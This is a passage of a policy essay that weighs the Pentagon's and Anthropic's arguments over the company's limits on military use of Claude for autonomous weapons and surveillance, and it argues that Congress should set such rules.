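The government's strongest argument is that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic. Officers also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that DoD call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. An officer facing a drone attack might not have time for a phone call. If several suppliers set different limits, an officer would also have to know which limits applied to which model.

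Anthropic's strongest argument is that a supplier should be able to refuse uses it considers unsafe, especially when the customer can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that DoD had many other suppliers. Anthropic also knows more than most customers about how its model fails. If the government punishes a supplier for warning that a model is unreliable, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet, and commanders will know less about the tools they use. Anthropic has warned that other American firms could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Trade associations told Lin that their members already feared similar treatment.

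Anthropic's case is stronger on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. Anthropic has relevant evidence about whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, which is partly a technical question. Legislators and courts are mainly the ones who should decide how much the government is allowed to monitor its citizens. Anthropic can refuse to take part in surveillance, but its expertise in AI gives it no special authority to decide what the law should allow.

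Anthropic couldn't see how DoD used Claude, so it couldn't check whether DoD complied with the two limits. The limits therefore fell short of full oversight and gave the company little veto power. Michael cited an incident in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation, but he did not claim that the company had tried to stop it, and Amodei told DoD that he had no objection. The limits worked more like a manufacturer's warning that a product is unsuitable for certain jobs, backed by the threat of losing the supplier. They would come closer to a veto if one company's model were so far ahead that DoD had no real alternative.

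A supplier can also abandon its own limits at any time. If Congress set the rules instead, as Rozenshtein recommends, they would bind every supplier and would not depend on one company's willingness to lose business.
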